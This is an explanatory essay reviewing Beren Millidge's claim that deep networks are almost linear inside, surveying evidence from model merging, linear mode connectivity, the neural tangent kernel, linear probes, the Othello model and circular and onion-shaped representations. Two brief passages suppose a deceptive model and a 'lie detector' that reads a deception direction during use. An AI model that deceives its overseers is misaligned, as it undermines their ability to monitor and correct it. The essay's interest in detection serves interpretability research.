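# Beren Millidge's "Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear"

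## The essay's claim and the first objections

*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* is a short essay by Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher with a background in computational neuroscience. He published it on his blog on 4 April 2023 and reposted it later that month on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety discuss their work. Millidge claims that neural networks, however complicated their behaviour, store what they know in a simple additive form, so researchers could read and adjust a network's concepts with elementary algebra. He marked the essay "Pretty speculative" and offered circumstantial evidence but no experiment of his own. His website lists him as a former Head of Research at the AI-safety company Conjecture. According to his CV, he cofounded the safety organisation Apollo Research in May 2023 and the AI developer Zyphra that July.

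### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. The lists are called activations, and they change with every input. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 entries, so you can think of it as a point in a space of 768 dimensions.

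A direction is a fixed vector in that space. Suppose a network that draws faces stores "long hair" as a direction. Pushing the activations along it should then lengthen the hair, and pushing them the opposite way should shorten it. Measuring how far the activations already lie along the direction should show how long the hair is. Millidge reasoned that anyone who found the right directions could amplify a concept, delete it, blend it with another, or build an internal "lie detector" that monitors the direction representing deception while the model runs.

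Researchers now call these ideas the linear representation hypothesis and steering vectors, though Millidge used neither term. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The strong form covers all concepts and the weak form covers some. Millidge wrote that networks are "(almost) completely secretly linear inside", which is very close to the strong form. A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations as it runs, to change its behaviour.

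### Four things that "linear" can mean

A function f is linear if adding inputs adds their outputs, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and scaling an input scales its output by the same factor, f(kx) = k·f(x). An early commenter on LessWrong asked what the inputs and outputs are in the essay's claim. People have given at least four answers: activations, weights, changes in weights, and meanings. Much of the disagreement about the essay comes from switching between them.

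A single artificial neuron is enough to show that a network's output is not a linear function of its input. The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so f(3) + f(−2) = 3 + 0 = 3, but f(3 + (−2)) = f(1) = 1. Balogh (2026) explains in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* why networks need such a function between layers. Without it, any number of layers multiply together into one matrix, and a deep network is equivalent to a shallow one. Millidge concedes in a footnote that a fully linear network would amount to "a glorified (and expensive) linear regression".

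A network's output could be linear in its weights when the input is held fixed, even if it is highly nonlinear in its input. A commenter gave the example of a·sin(x) + b·cos(y), whose output doubles when a and b double but may change in almost any way when x and y double. The neural tangent kernel, a theory that treats a very wide network as linear in its weights near their starting values, describes this situation.

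The claim that concepts are represented as directions is about the activations at some point inside the network. The earlier layers that compute those activations may be arbitrarily nonlinear.

**Each layer as a function of the layer before.** Later papers with similar titles claim that each layer's activations are a nearly linear function of the previous layer's. The essay does not claim this, but readers easily confuse the two claims. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) searched for the matrix that best predicts one layer's activations from the previous layer's, in language models of the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. They got 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The score is high largely because a transformer, the design behind modern language models, keeps a running total to which each layer adds a comparatively small amount,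 so each total is nearly a copy of the last and easy to predict from it. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the running total to isolate what each layer had added, linearity fell markedly.

More recent work measures the layer's own contribution from the start. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) studied the feed-forward blocks of three small language models, which are the parts of each layer that apply the bending function, and calculated how much of each block's output the best possible linear map reproduces on new text. Within GPT-2 alone, the share ranged from 0.996 in one early block to 0.22 in a later one. The second block of GPT-2 scored 0.95, while the second block of Pythia-160m, a model with the same width, depth and bending function, scored 0.45. Replacing that block with a linear map raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts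 text, by 1.1 points in GPT-2 and 63 in Pythia. How linear a block is therefore depends on training and is not fixed by the architecture. Whipp also found that the measurement is easy to get wrong, since a linear map fitted by 3,000 steps of ordinary training reached only about 0.25 on the GPT-2 block where the exact solution scores 0.95.

Balogh replaced feed-forward blocks with linear maps, one at a time, in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. In GPT-2 Large, none of the 36 replacements raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the least harmful replacement raised perplexity by 1.9%, and replacing the first block raised it by 513%. Whether a model needed the nonlinearity depended on context and could hardly be predicted from the word alone.

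One of the essay's commenters wondered whether anyone had tried applying a nonlinearity to only some of a network's outputs. Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, did roughly that with image classifiers and translation models, and found that removing nonlinear units early in training hurt performance considerably more than removing them late. Perhaps networks need more nonlinearity to learn than they do afterwards.

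These results are interesting, but they all come from small models and are less relevant to the essay than the papers' titles suggest. A strongly nonlinear layer can still produce an output that lies along a single direction, and a perfectly linear layer can't straighten a concept that is curved in its input. A matrix can stretch a circle into an ellipse or squash it flat, but it can't unroll it into a line. The essay's case rests on two kinds of evidence, one about the weights and the other about concepts as directions.

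### Seventeen pieces of evidence

Millidge lists seventeen observations, some of them very brief ("Logit lens works" is a complete entry). Eight are about weights:

- Averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point gives a working model.
- Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion merge quite different models by taking a weighted sum, "and it works!"
- A moving average over the snapshots saved during training beats every individual snapshot.
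- LoRAs, which are compact sets of weight changes for customising a model, can add up to a combined effect.
- So can task vectors, the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it.
- ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, works by making a very simple change to one weight matrix.
- Linear mode connectivity is the property that the loss, or training error, stays low all along the straight line between two models' weights. Millidge pairs it with Git Re-Basin, which reorders one network's neurons to match another's before averaging the two.
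- "SVD directions" come from a standard way of splitting a weight matrix into its main components.

Eight more concern activations:

- In older image generators (VAEs and GANs), moving along a direction in the inner space adds sunglasses or long hair to a face.
- The logit lens applies a language model's final readout step to its middle layers, and often finds a sensible guess at the next word already there.
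- Linear probes, weighted sums of activations trained to read off whether a concept is present, pick up "a fair amount of signal".
- Colin Burns's method finds a direction for something like truth without anyone labelling which statements are true.
- "Naive diff based editing" works at all. Millidge does not elaborate, but the phrase probably covers adding the difference between two sets of activations, which is steering under another name.
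- Linear maps can translate between the activations of different models, and even between images and text.
- Erasing a linear subspace, meaning one direction or a few together, often removes a specific concept.
- People "keep finding" linear representations, sometimes without looking for them.

The remaining item is that linear methods work tolerably well on recordings from brains. It is an analogy, and Millidge rests little on it.

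For several items on the list, Millidge reports only that something works better than expected, with no figure for how well. He says ROME works "not perfectly but pretty well", which could be true even if the model were substantially nonlinear. Still, the items come from many different subfields, and a reader who expected neural networks to be hopelessly complicated would not have predicted them.

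### A linear space inside a nonlinear network

One commenter thought it would be easy to settle the matter by feeding pairs of images x and y to a network f trained to classify photographs, then computing f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) and, for a number k, f(kx) − k·f(x). If the network is almost linear, both differences should be small compared with the usual distance between its outputs for two unrelated photographs.

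Millidge replied that the test checked the wrong thing, since the mapping from input to output is "clearly" not linear. In what he called an oversimplified picture, the network consists of two nonlinear functions, an encoder that turns the input x into an inner representation z and a decoder that turns z into the output y. The hypothesis is that z is approximately linear, meaning that when two z's are added, or one is scaled along some direction, the decoder produces an output in which the corresponding concepts have been added or scaled.

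Logarithms are a simple example of this. Suppose the encoder takes the base-10 logarithm of a number and the decoder raises 10 to the power it receives. The encoder turns 100 into 2 and 1,000 into 3. Their sum is 5, which decodes to 100,000. Neither function is linear, but adding the encoded numbers multiplies the originals. Similarly, doubling the encoded 2 gives 4, which decodes to 10,000, the square of 100.

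One commenter suggested a more realistic example, while admitting it was a guess. Adding photographs of two objects pixel by pixel produces a double exposure, but adding an image generator's internal representations of those objects might produce one proper picture containing both. Millidge replied that this was precisely the kind of linearity he meant, and that similar editing already worked in Stable Diffusion.

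This clears up the misunderstanding but makes the claim much harder to test. Everyone knows what a sum of logarithms should decode to, but for a real network, someone has to choose which layer counts as z and decide what the right output for a sum would be. Millidge says only that sums should decode to "the appropriate outputs".

A later invention shows how much freedom that leaves. Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, built networks called Linearizers. These have the form f(x) = h⁻¹(A·g(x)), where g and h are invertible neural networks and A is an ordinary matrix. This architecture implements Millidge's picture, with the linear step in the middle. The paper also defines a new way to add two inputs, which is to apply g to each, add the results, and apply g⁻¹ to the sum. If g is the logarithm,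 the new "sum" of 100 and 1,000 is 100,000, as above. The whole network is strictly linear under these redefined operations.

The design helps when a network has to run many times in a row. If the input and output share coordinates, the decoder of one step cancels the encoder of the next, and a long chain of steps becomes a single matrix. Berman and colleagues used this to reduce an image generator's 100 steps to one. The full 100 steps scored 127 on a standard error measure (lower is better), the collapsed version scored 131, and an ordinary single step scored 405. They acknowledge that absolute image quality is not competitive and that invertible networks are harder to train than standard ones.

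Linearizers are linear by design, so they aren't evidence that ordinary networks are linear inside. If anything, they show that the loose version of the claim is too easy to satisfy. Berman and colleagues prove that a Linearizer can fit any finite set of training examples as closely as one likes. So whatever a network has learned from its training examples, a linear step in some coordinates reproduces it. For the essay's claim to be substantial, the coordinates must be the network's own activations, the addition must be ordinary addition, and the directions must mean something to the people using them.

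### How linear is "almost"?

When pressed with counter-evidence, Millidge estimated that networks are probably "90% linear" in how they represent features, though he called this a "completely uncalibrated number". He added that getting 90% of the way would be massive progress.

It is unclear what the 90% is a percentage of. It could mean that nine in ten concepts are directions, in which case linear tools may miss the rest entirely. It could also mean that a direction captures 90% of each concept, in which case linear tools would pick up every concept slightly imprecisely. The difference matters a lot to someone trying to catch a deceptive model.

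Millidge also suggests why networks might be almost linear. Concepts may combine additively. Training seems to favour simple solutions, such as linear ones. Additive representations compress well and carry over to new data, while strongly nonlinear functions are hard to learn by the usual training methods. He also appeals to the neural tangent kernel, though he agreed in the comments that this explanation was "bad in its specifics".

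Commenters added their own arguments. One argued from physics that the energy of a large system is roughly the sum of the energies of its well-separated parts, and that the same holds for the logarithm of its probability, so a good summary of the world might naturally be additive. The commenter warned that the mathematics was not ready. Another argued that networks seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions (superposition), so the concepts overlap a little, and a representation that responds nonlinearly to this overlap would be fragile. That commenter suspected there was a proof but did not have one.

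Millidge's last suggestion is that people may only be able to perceive linear features, and "we just miss all the massively nonlinear stuff". He calls this the failure case and says the danger lies there.

### The rival views

Zach Furman raised a version of that worry in the comments. Linear algebra is probably the tool that machine-learning researchers know best, and it may be "a hammer that makes everything look like a nail". A linear probe can succeed or fail, but it cannot reveal a nonlinear structure such as a spiral. If researchers mostly search with linear tools and mostly publish what they find, we should expect a long list of linear findings whether or not the rest of the network is linear. Furman thought almost-linear features were plausible in advance, which made it more significant that no decisive proof had turned up when so many skilled people had been in a position to find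 it. He also disagreed that linear methods were the only practical option, since he saw tractable ways to study the nonlinear case.

A more moderate view, the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, is that some concepts are directions and others are not. It is a strong candidate for the default view because it is compatible with all seventeen observations on Millidge's list. Someone who holds it can accept them all and still deny that the next concept, perhaps the one that matters for safety, will be a direction. One commenter pointed to research on erasing concepts whose encodings were partly nonlinear. A nonlinear method could remove some of the information, but a different nonlinear method could still recover the concept from what was left. Another commenter reported that two dimensions captured much of a model's gender distinction, but that the best direction for a given concept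 seemed to change from layer to layer. The best directions fifteen layers apart had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The commenter who had proposed the direct test was the harshest critic, calling the evidence "a big non sequitur" and the claim itself "fundamentally wrong". Millidge's clarification deals with the test but not with this complaint. He assumes, without argument, that weights and activations both behave well because they reflect the same linear inner space. Averaging two models' weights could work well even if the models stored every concept along a curve. Success with small changes is also weak evidence, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range. Another commenter, who professed no expertise, made the same point about ReLU networks. These consist of flat pieces joined at the bends,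 so averaging weights may work locally even though the network as a whole is far from linear. If so, half of Millidge's list shows only that the models people chose to combine were already close together.

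## What arithmetic on weights shows

Most of the observations about weights in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* come down to one formula. Suppose several people fine-tune copies of the same base model, one on mathematics, another on code, and so on. Each copy then has its own task vector, and merging the models means calculating

merged weights = base weights + scale × (sum of the task vectors)

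With n models and a scale of 1/n, this is the plain average of their weights. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) gives a more general version in which each task vector has its own coefficient. Setting a task's coefficient to −1 is supposed to make the model forget that task.

LoRA adapters are compressed task vectors. Each stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 needs about 66,000 numbers, while the full change needs 16.8 million. Mixing two adapters is the same operation as adding two task vectors.

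ROME, the method for editing facts, replaces a single weight matrix W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. For an activation x, this changes the matrix's output by u times the dot product of v and x, so the output moves along u unless x is perpendicular to v. For the edit to change one fact and leave others alone, the activations for that fact must share a component along v that other activations lack. ROME is therefore more relevant than the merging results to the essay's main claim, that concepts are directions.

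### Small steps look linear

The essay's critics noted that merging might work only because any smooth function is nearly linear over small steps. For example, sin(0.1) + sin(0.1) is 0.1997, which is within 1% of sin(0.2), or 0.1987. With steps ten times larger, the approximation fails, since sin(1) + sin(1) is 1.68 but sin(2) is only 0.91.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the equivalent result for merging. If two models have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the loss of their average exceeds the average of their losses by at most (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. Halving the distance between the models cuts this maximum to a quarter. The bound does not depend on how the network stores concepts. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to be close together, which is enough to make averaging fairly safe.

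The benefit of averaging snapshots from a single training run has an even more ordinary explanation. Suppose the loss is w² and training keeps bouncing between w = 1 and w = −1. Every snapshot has a loss of 1, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 0. Any smooth loss is roughly bowl-shaped around a typical minimum, so the average of points scattered around the bowl will often have a lower loss than any of them, regardless of how the network works internally.

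### How far merging goes

The gains from merging are smaller than "it works!" suggests. Hitit and colleagues took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets of these versions using six methods and tested the results on sixteen standard benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved on the base model. About half of the merged pairs and every merge of six or more beat the base model. The gains were generally less than one percentage point.

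The effect is modest but real. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned versions beat their own base model, yet adding their changes together raised the average score. For three of the four base models, the merged models also beat the best single fine-tuned version.

Some of the more sophisticated methods discard changes whose signs conflict, and others even out the strength of the directions in which the weights moved. Two of them, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, moved the weights several times further from the base model than task arithmetic did, and they performed worse as more models were merged. With all twelve models, Iso-C lost 5.4 points on average. Hitit and colleagues attribute the success of task arithmetic to its staying close to the base model, which it does because diverse changes partly cancel when averaged. This pattern would be expected if linearity held only near the base model.

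Merging can also fail badly on one task while barely affecting another. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on eight language tasks and averaged the eight resulting models in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. Accuracy on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, fell from 96.0% to 94.5%. On WNLI, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. WNLI is a tiny test, so its exact figure means little, but accuracy on the much larger QQP also fell, from 88.0% to 63.2%.

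In a second experiment, they merged each of 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its original performance, and in two thirds of the groups the worst-hit task lost more than 30%. The results depended heavily on which tasks were merged, but the choice of merging method had no statistically detectable effect.

To find out what makes tasks incompatible, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B models. They compared the losses with four measures of how much the weight changes clashed, such as how often the two models had moved a weight in opposite directions. None of the four was a statistically significant predictor of failure. A fifth measure, the distance between the two models' activations on the same text, was a significant predictor for four of the five merging methods. In one group of adapters, using this measure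 to replace the most incompatible task with a more compatible one cut the worst loss from 71% to under 20%.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing because it assumes that an averaged model's activations are the average of the original models' activations, which is close to assuming the linearity in question.

The four weight measures are all ratios or angles, so they would be the same if every weight change were ten times larger. They therefore can't show whether the distance between two models matters. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that does depend on distance, calculated from the variance of the task vectors across models. For two models, the variance at each weight is a quarter of the squared difference between their values, so apart from some rescaling, the score measures how far apart the models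 are.

Among 22 merges, the score flagged five of the seven that went badly and none of the fifteen harmless ones. Lee and colleagues made fourteen predictions before testing, and twelve were right. Merges with more disagreement in sign, which many merging methods try to remove, tended to go better.

They also deliberately made two models diverge. Starting from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, they trained one copy on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens (word pieces) each, averaging their weights did no harm. They then continued training at five times the learning rate for up to another billion tokens. Both models improved further in their own fields, but the averaged model scored 20.3 points below the original.

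When Lee and colleagues merged a mathematics specialist with a coding specialist, the merged model scored 49.5, compared with 68.0 for the base model. Scaling the merged weight change down to 2.2% of its size brought the score back to 68.1, but left very little of either specialist.

One of the two bad merges that the score missed combined a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version. These models are close to each other but far from the base model, and the merging recipe applied only half of their average change. The merged model probably ended up partway between the base and the coding models, where neither's weights work. So distance seems to matter here too, but from the base model rather than between the two specialists.

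Millidge can fairly reply that weight changes can be added together over a large enough range to be useful. Fine-tuning teaches a model new skills with changes within that range, which no one could have safely assumed in advance. Still, the finding only covers small changes to a trained model's weights.

### Networks that start apart

Networks trained from separate random starts are a harder test. Millidge mentions merging "totally different models" of Stable Diffusion, but most popular variants descend from a few released models, so they are related too.

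Plain averaging of separately trained networks usually fails because equivalent units can be in different positions in each network, which has little to do with nonlinearity. For example, a network with one input x and two ReLU units, with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two units changes both sets of weights to (−1, 1), but the network still computes x. If you average the two versions, every weight is zero and the output is always 0.

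Permutation symmetry means that reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A layer of only ten units has 3.6 million orderings. Nothing makes separately trained networks arrive at the same ordering, but fine-tuned copies get theirs from the base model.

One commenter on the essay cited *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, a paper by Lubana and colleagues, as counter-evidence. The commenter described models that reach their decisions by different mechanisms and lie in separate low-loss regions, with no straight low-loss path between them. Millidge, who had not yet read the paper, replied that symmetries disconnect networks by default, and that once you account for them "things become connected and linear again". He asked whether the paper's point was any different.

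Researchers have since tested the first part of that reply on language models by measuring the barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between two models, compared with the models' own losses. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch and found a barrier of 4.35. Reordering units reduced it only to 1.58. But transformers have other symmetries. For instance, you can rotate the space that carries activations from layer to layer if you adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. When the researchers also searched for the best rotation, the barrier fell to 0.41. For small image-recognition transformers, it fell to zero.

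In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 7 billion weights and transformed both models instead of only one. The last column of the table gives the remaining barrier as perplexity relative to the original models.

| Pair of models | Barrier, plain averaging | Barrier after alignment | Perplexity at the worst point |
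|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 style (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 0.41 | 1.5 times |
| Pythia-6.9B (Li and Shen) | 3.74 | 0.18 | 1.2 times |
| 1.8B models trained on different data (Li and Shen) | 7.50 | 0.55 | 1.7 times |
| OLMo-7B (Li and Shen) | 8.10 | 1.53 | 4.6 times |

Millidge was largely right that symmetries account for most of the barrier. But scale alone doesn't remove the rest, since Pythia and OLMo are about the same size and ended up very differently. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training all contribute.

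The figures probably also overstate how well the merged models work. Li and Shen chose the transformations by training on Wikipedia text, then measured the barrier on more Wikipedia text. A blend of 90% one Pythia-6.9B model and 10% the other reached a perplexity of 9.7, better than the roughly 13 that each original scored. This suggests the procedure was partly adapting the models to Wikipedia. On other tasks the merged models did much worse. At 1 billion weights, the original Pythia answered 57% of a set of easy science questions correctly, and the aligned merge answered 37%. Guessing would give about 25%.

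The second part of the commenter's objection still holds. Symmetries change how a network lays out its computation but not the computation itself, so no reordering or rotation will make two networks the same if they use different mechanisms. Song and Zheng summarise Lubana and colleagues as showing that models relying on fundamentally different features cannot be connected by simple paths. The pairs in the table had the same architecture and mostly similar training data, so they are not a strong test of that claim.

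Work on very wide networks complicates the arguments on both sides. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) showed that you can average two image classifiers without any reordering if they are wide enough, which in their experiments meant 16 to 32 times the usual width. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

The reason is that the two networks barely interfere with each other. Suppose network A uses only the first of two ReLU units, with input and output weights of (1, 0), and network B uses only the second, with weights of (0, 1). Both compute ReLU(x). Their average has weights of ½ everywhere and computes ¼ReLU(x) + ¼ReLU(x), which is half the correct output. Both networks' computations continue in the merged network at a smaller scale, so it behaves like the two networks voting. In a classifier, the smaller scale does not change which label scores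 highest, and rescaling the final outputs restores sensible probabilities.

In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) reordered units to keep the two networks from interfering with each other, and needed less extra width. They also added the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits to those of one that recognises clothes, and got a network that does both. Merging can therefore succeed because two networks share almost nothing, not only because they share their features. This weakens the inference from merging to a common linear inner space, though the experiments cover only small image datasets.

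### The neural tangent kernel

Millidge's appeal to the neural tangent kernel rests on the idea that as networks get larger, each weight needs to move less during training. If the weights W stay near their starting values W₀, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

f(x, W) ≈ f(x, W₀) + ∇f(x, W₀) · (W − W₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient, which lists how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The right-hand side is linear in W, though not necessarily in x. Training then amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features, the entries of ∇f(x, W₀). The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are by those features. Millidge added that if representations are roughly linear at random initialization, they might stay that way if the weights barely change during training.

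One commenter objected that the kernels of realistic networks keep changing during training, and that real networks improve with more data faster than any of those kernels predict. Millidge accepted this objection, though he thought the theory still gave useful explanations "at a very coarse level of granularity". Another commenter then raised the more basic problem that a network in this regime can't learn features. Its features come from the random starting weights, and training only changes how much the network relies on each one. Pretraining on one task would therefore produce no new features for a later task to use.

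That is a problem for the essay, because nearly all of its merging examples start from a pretrained model whose learned features make fine-tuning worthwhile. It is more plausible to take W₀ as the pretrained weights and apply the expansion only to fine-tuning, where the weight changes really are small. This could explain why task vectors add. But the features in ∇f(x, W₀) can be arbitrarily nonlinear functions of the input, so even a perfect fit would not show whether the network stores its concepts as directions.

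## Whether concepts are stored as directions

Researchers can check directly whether concepts are directions only by looking at activations, and they were finding directions there long before the essay. In 2013 they noticed that the vectors language models assign to words obey rough equations such as king − queen ≈ man − woman. If such equations held in general, adding the same vector to any male word's vector would give the vector for its female counterpart. How well they hold depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

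### Making the hypothesis testable

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis covers all concepts, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak form covers only some concepts and is almost impossible to refute, because, as Lee and colleagues complain in their survey, its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the concept isn't one of those covered. Supporting examples are weak evidence too, since finding a direction for gender in one model is little reason to expect one for sentiment in that model or for gender in another. Lee and colleagues count 447 new papers using the hypothesis by name in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and most of them rely on the weak form.

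Their alternative is to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and make two separate claims. The first is that some weighted sum of the layer's activations predicts the concept on that data, with an error below a stated limit. The second is that editing that part of the activations changes the model's output in the way that changing the concept should. A linear probe can support only the first claim.

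By this standard, Millidge's "90% linear" would have to be a success rate over many such claims. Nobody has calculated that rate, and there is no agreed list of concepts to use.

### Othello

The board state in the Othello model is the best example of a concept that looked nonlinear until researchers described it differently. The model is a small transformer trained only to predict a legal next move from a list of earlier moves, with no board in its input. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, found that a nonlinear probe could read from the model's activations which squares held black or white pieces, while linear probes did poorly.

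In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model to predict whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Probes for black and white had scored between 62% and 75%, depending on the layer, and always guessing the most common answer scores 62%. Probes for "mine" and "yours" scored between 91% and 99.6%.

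If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a piece's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of two numbers gives their product, so the linear probe failed where the nonlinear probe, which can multiply them, succeeded.

The model also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations to flip a piece, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier and much more complicated nonlinear method. The board doesn't fully explain the model's predictions, though, since late in the game the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable.

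This result supports Millidge's view, but it also makes the strong form harder to refute. Whenever a linear probe fails, a defender can say that the researchers chose the wrong concept and that the right one will be found later. Lee and colleagues ask that the concept be named in advance, which prevents this defense.

### Circles, spirals and onions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes concepts that don't fit on a single line in any obvious way. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lie in order around a circle.

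To see whether models use the circle, they asked questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. They then moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation vector from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so finding the circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

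A model that represents the days of the week as a circle only partly conflicts with Millidge's claim. No single steering vector can mean "one day later", because adding such a vector v seven times would bring Monday back to Monday, so 7v = 0 and v must be zero. But a linear measurement can still identify the day. Along Wednesday's direction, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero, so a simple cutoff picks out Wednesday. Moving every day forward is also a linear operation, but it requires a rotation matrix rather than an added vector.

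Engels and colleagues call their circles linear because they lie in a small flat subspace, and nonlinear only in that one dimension isn't enough. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also treats a two-dimensional circle as compatible with linearity. So the circle refutes the strong form if each concept has to be one direction, but it weakens the essay much less, because Millidge already counts erasing "a linear subspace" as a linear method. He can't interpolate freely, though, because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is inside the circle and doesn't represent any day.

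Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) retested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. It confirmed the shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by about a minute, while an equally large push perpendicular to the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

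So the model seems to represent the days as seven separate points and the time of day as an ordinary direction, which is closer to Millidge's view than a continuous ring would be. Changing the words before the day also had an additive effect, moving all seven points by roughly the same vector. Subtracting that vector reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

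The survey by Lee and colleagues also lists spirals, which three language models use to represent numbers in two-digit addition and Llama 3 70B uses to represent the periodic table. This kind of spiral is a circle that also advances along a line, so a linear probe would capture part of it.

The clearest counterexample comes from recurrent neural networks, an older type that reads one item at a time. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorise a sequence and repeat it. Some of them marked each position in the sequence by the size of a vector rather than its direction, in nested layers like an onion. Any direction cuts across several layers, so no subspace isolates one position. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, found only this solution. Networks with 128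 units or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although they too were compatible with the onion mechanism. Perhaps networks learn such codes when they are short of space, in which case large language models would be less likely to use them.

Concept erasure gives weaker evidence against the strong form. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), which one of the essay's commenters cited, tried to remove gender from a language model's representations by mapping the activations into a larger space, where certain curved patterns become straight, and erasing the concept there. Some gender information remained, which matters to anyone who needs it removed, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. Similarly, a probe that can multiply will find black and white in the Othello model whether or not the model uses them.

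### Why directions?

The essay and its commenters offered several explanations for linearity besides the neural tangent kernel, and later findings support some better than others.

One of Millidge's suggestions was that natural concepts are additive summaries of the world. This fits the way context shifts all the weekdays together. But the days of the week are clearly a natural concept, and they form a cycle, so additivity can't be a general property of natural concepts.

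Another explanation was that training prefers simple solutions, and linear ones are simple. If so, you might expect the smallest networks to be the most linear, yet the onion codes appeared in the smallest ones. Razzhigaev and colleagues, who reported the layer-to-layer score of 0.99, also found that layers became less linear during pretraining and more linear again during fine-tuning. A training penalty that made the layers of a 650-million-weight model less linear raised its average score on a set of language tests from 43.3 to 46.1. These results concern layers, not concepts, so they don't refute the explanation, but they make a general pull towards linearity less plausible.

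A more mathematical explanation starts from how language models choose words. The last layer's activation vector h gives each word y a probability proportional to exp(h · u(y)), where u(y) is a fixed vector for that word. It follows that

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = h · (u(king) − u(queen))

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of activations, so a linear probe can read the model's preference between the two words exactly. Theorists have built on this to prove that training favours storing concepts as directions, but as Lee and colleagues point out, the proofs cover only the last layer. Probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, such as layer 15 in one 28-layer model. Most of the nonlinear representations in the survey come from the last layer, where the proofs would lead you to expect linear ones.

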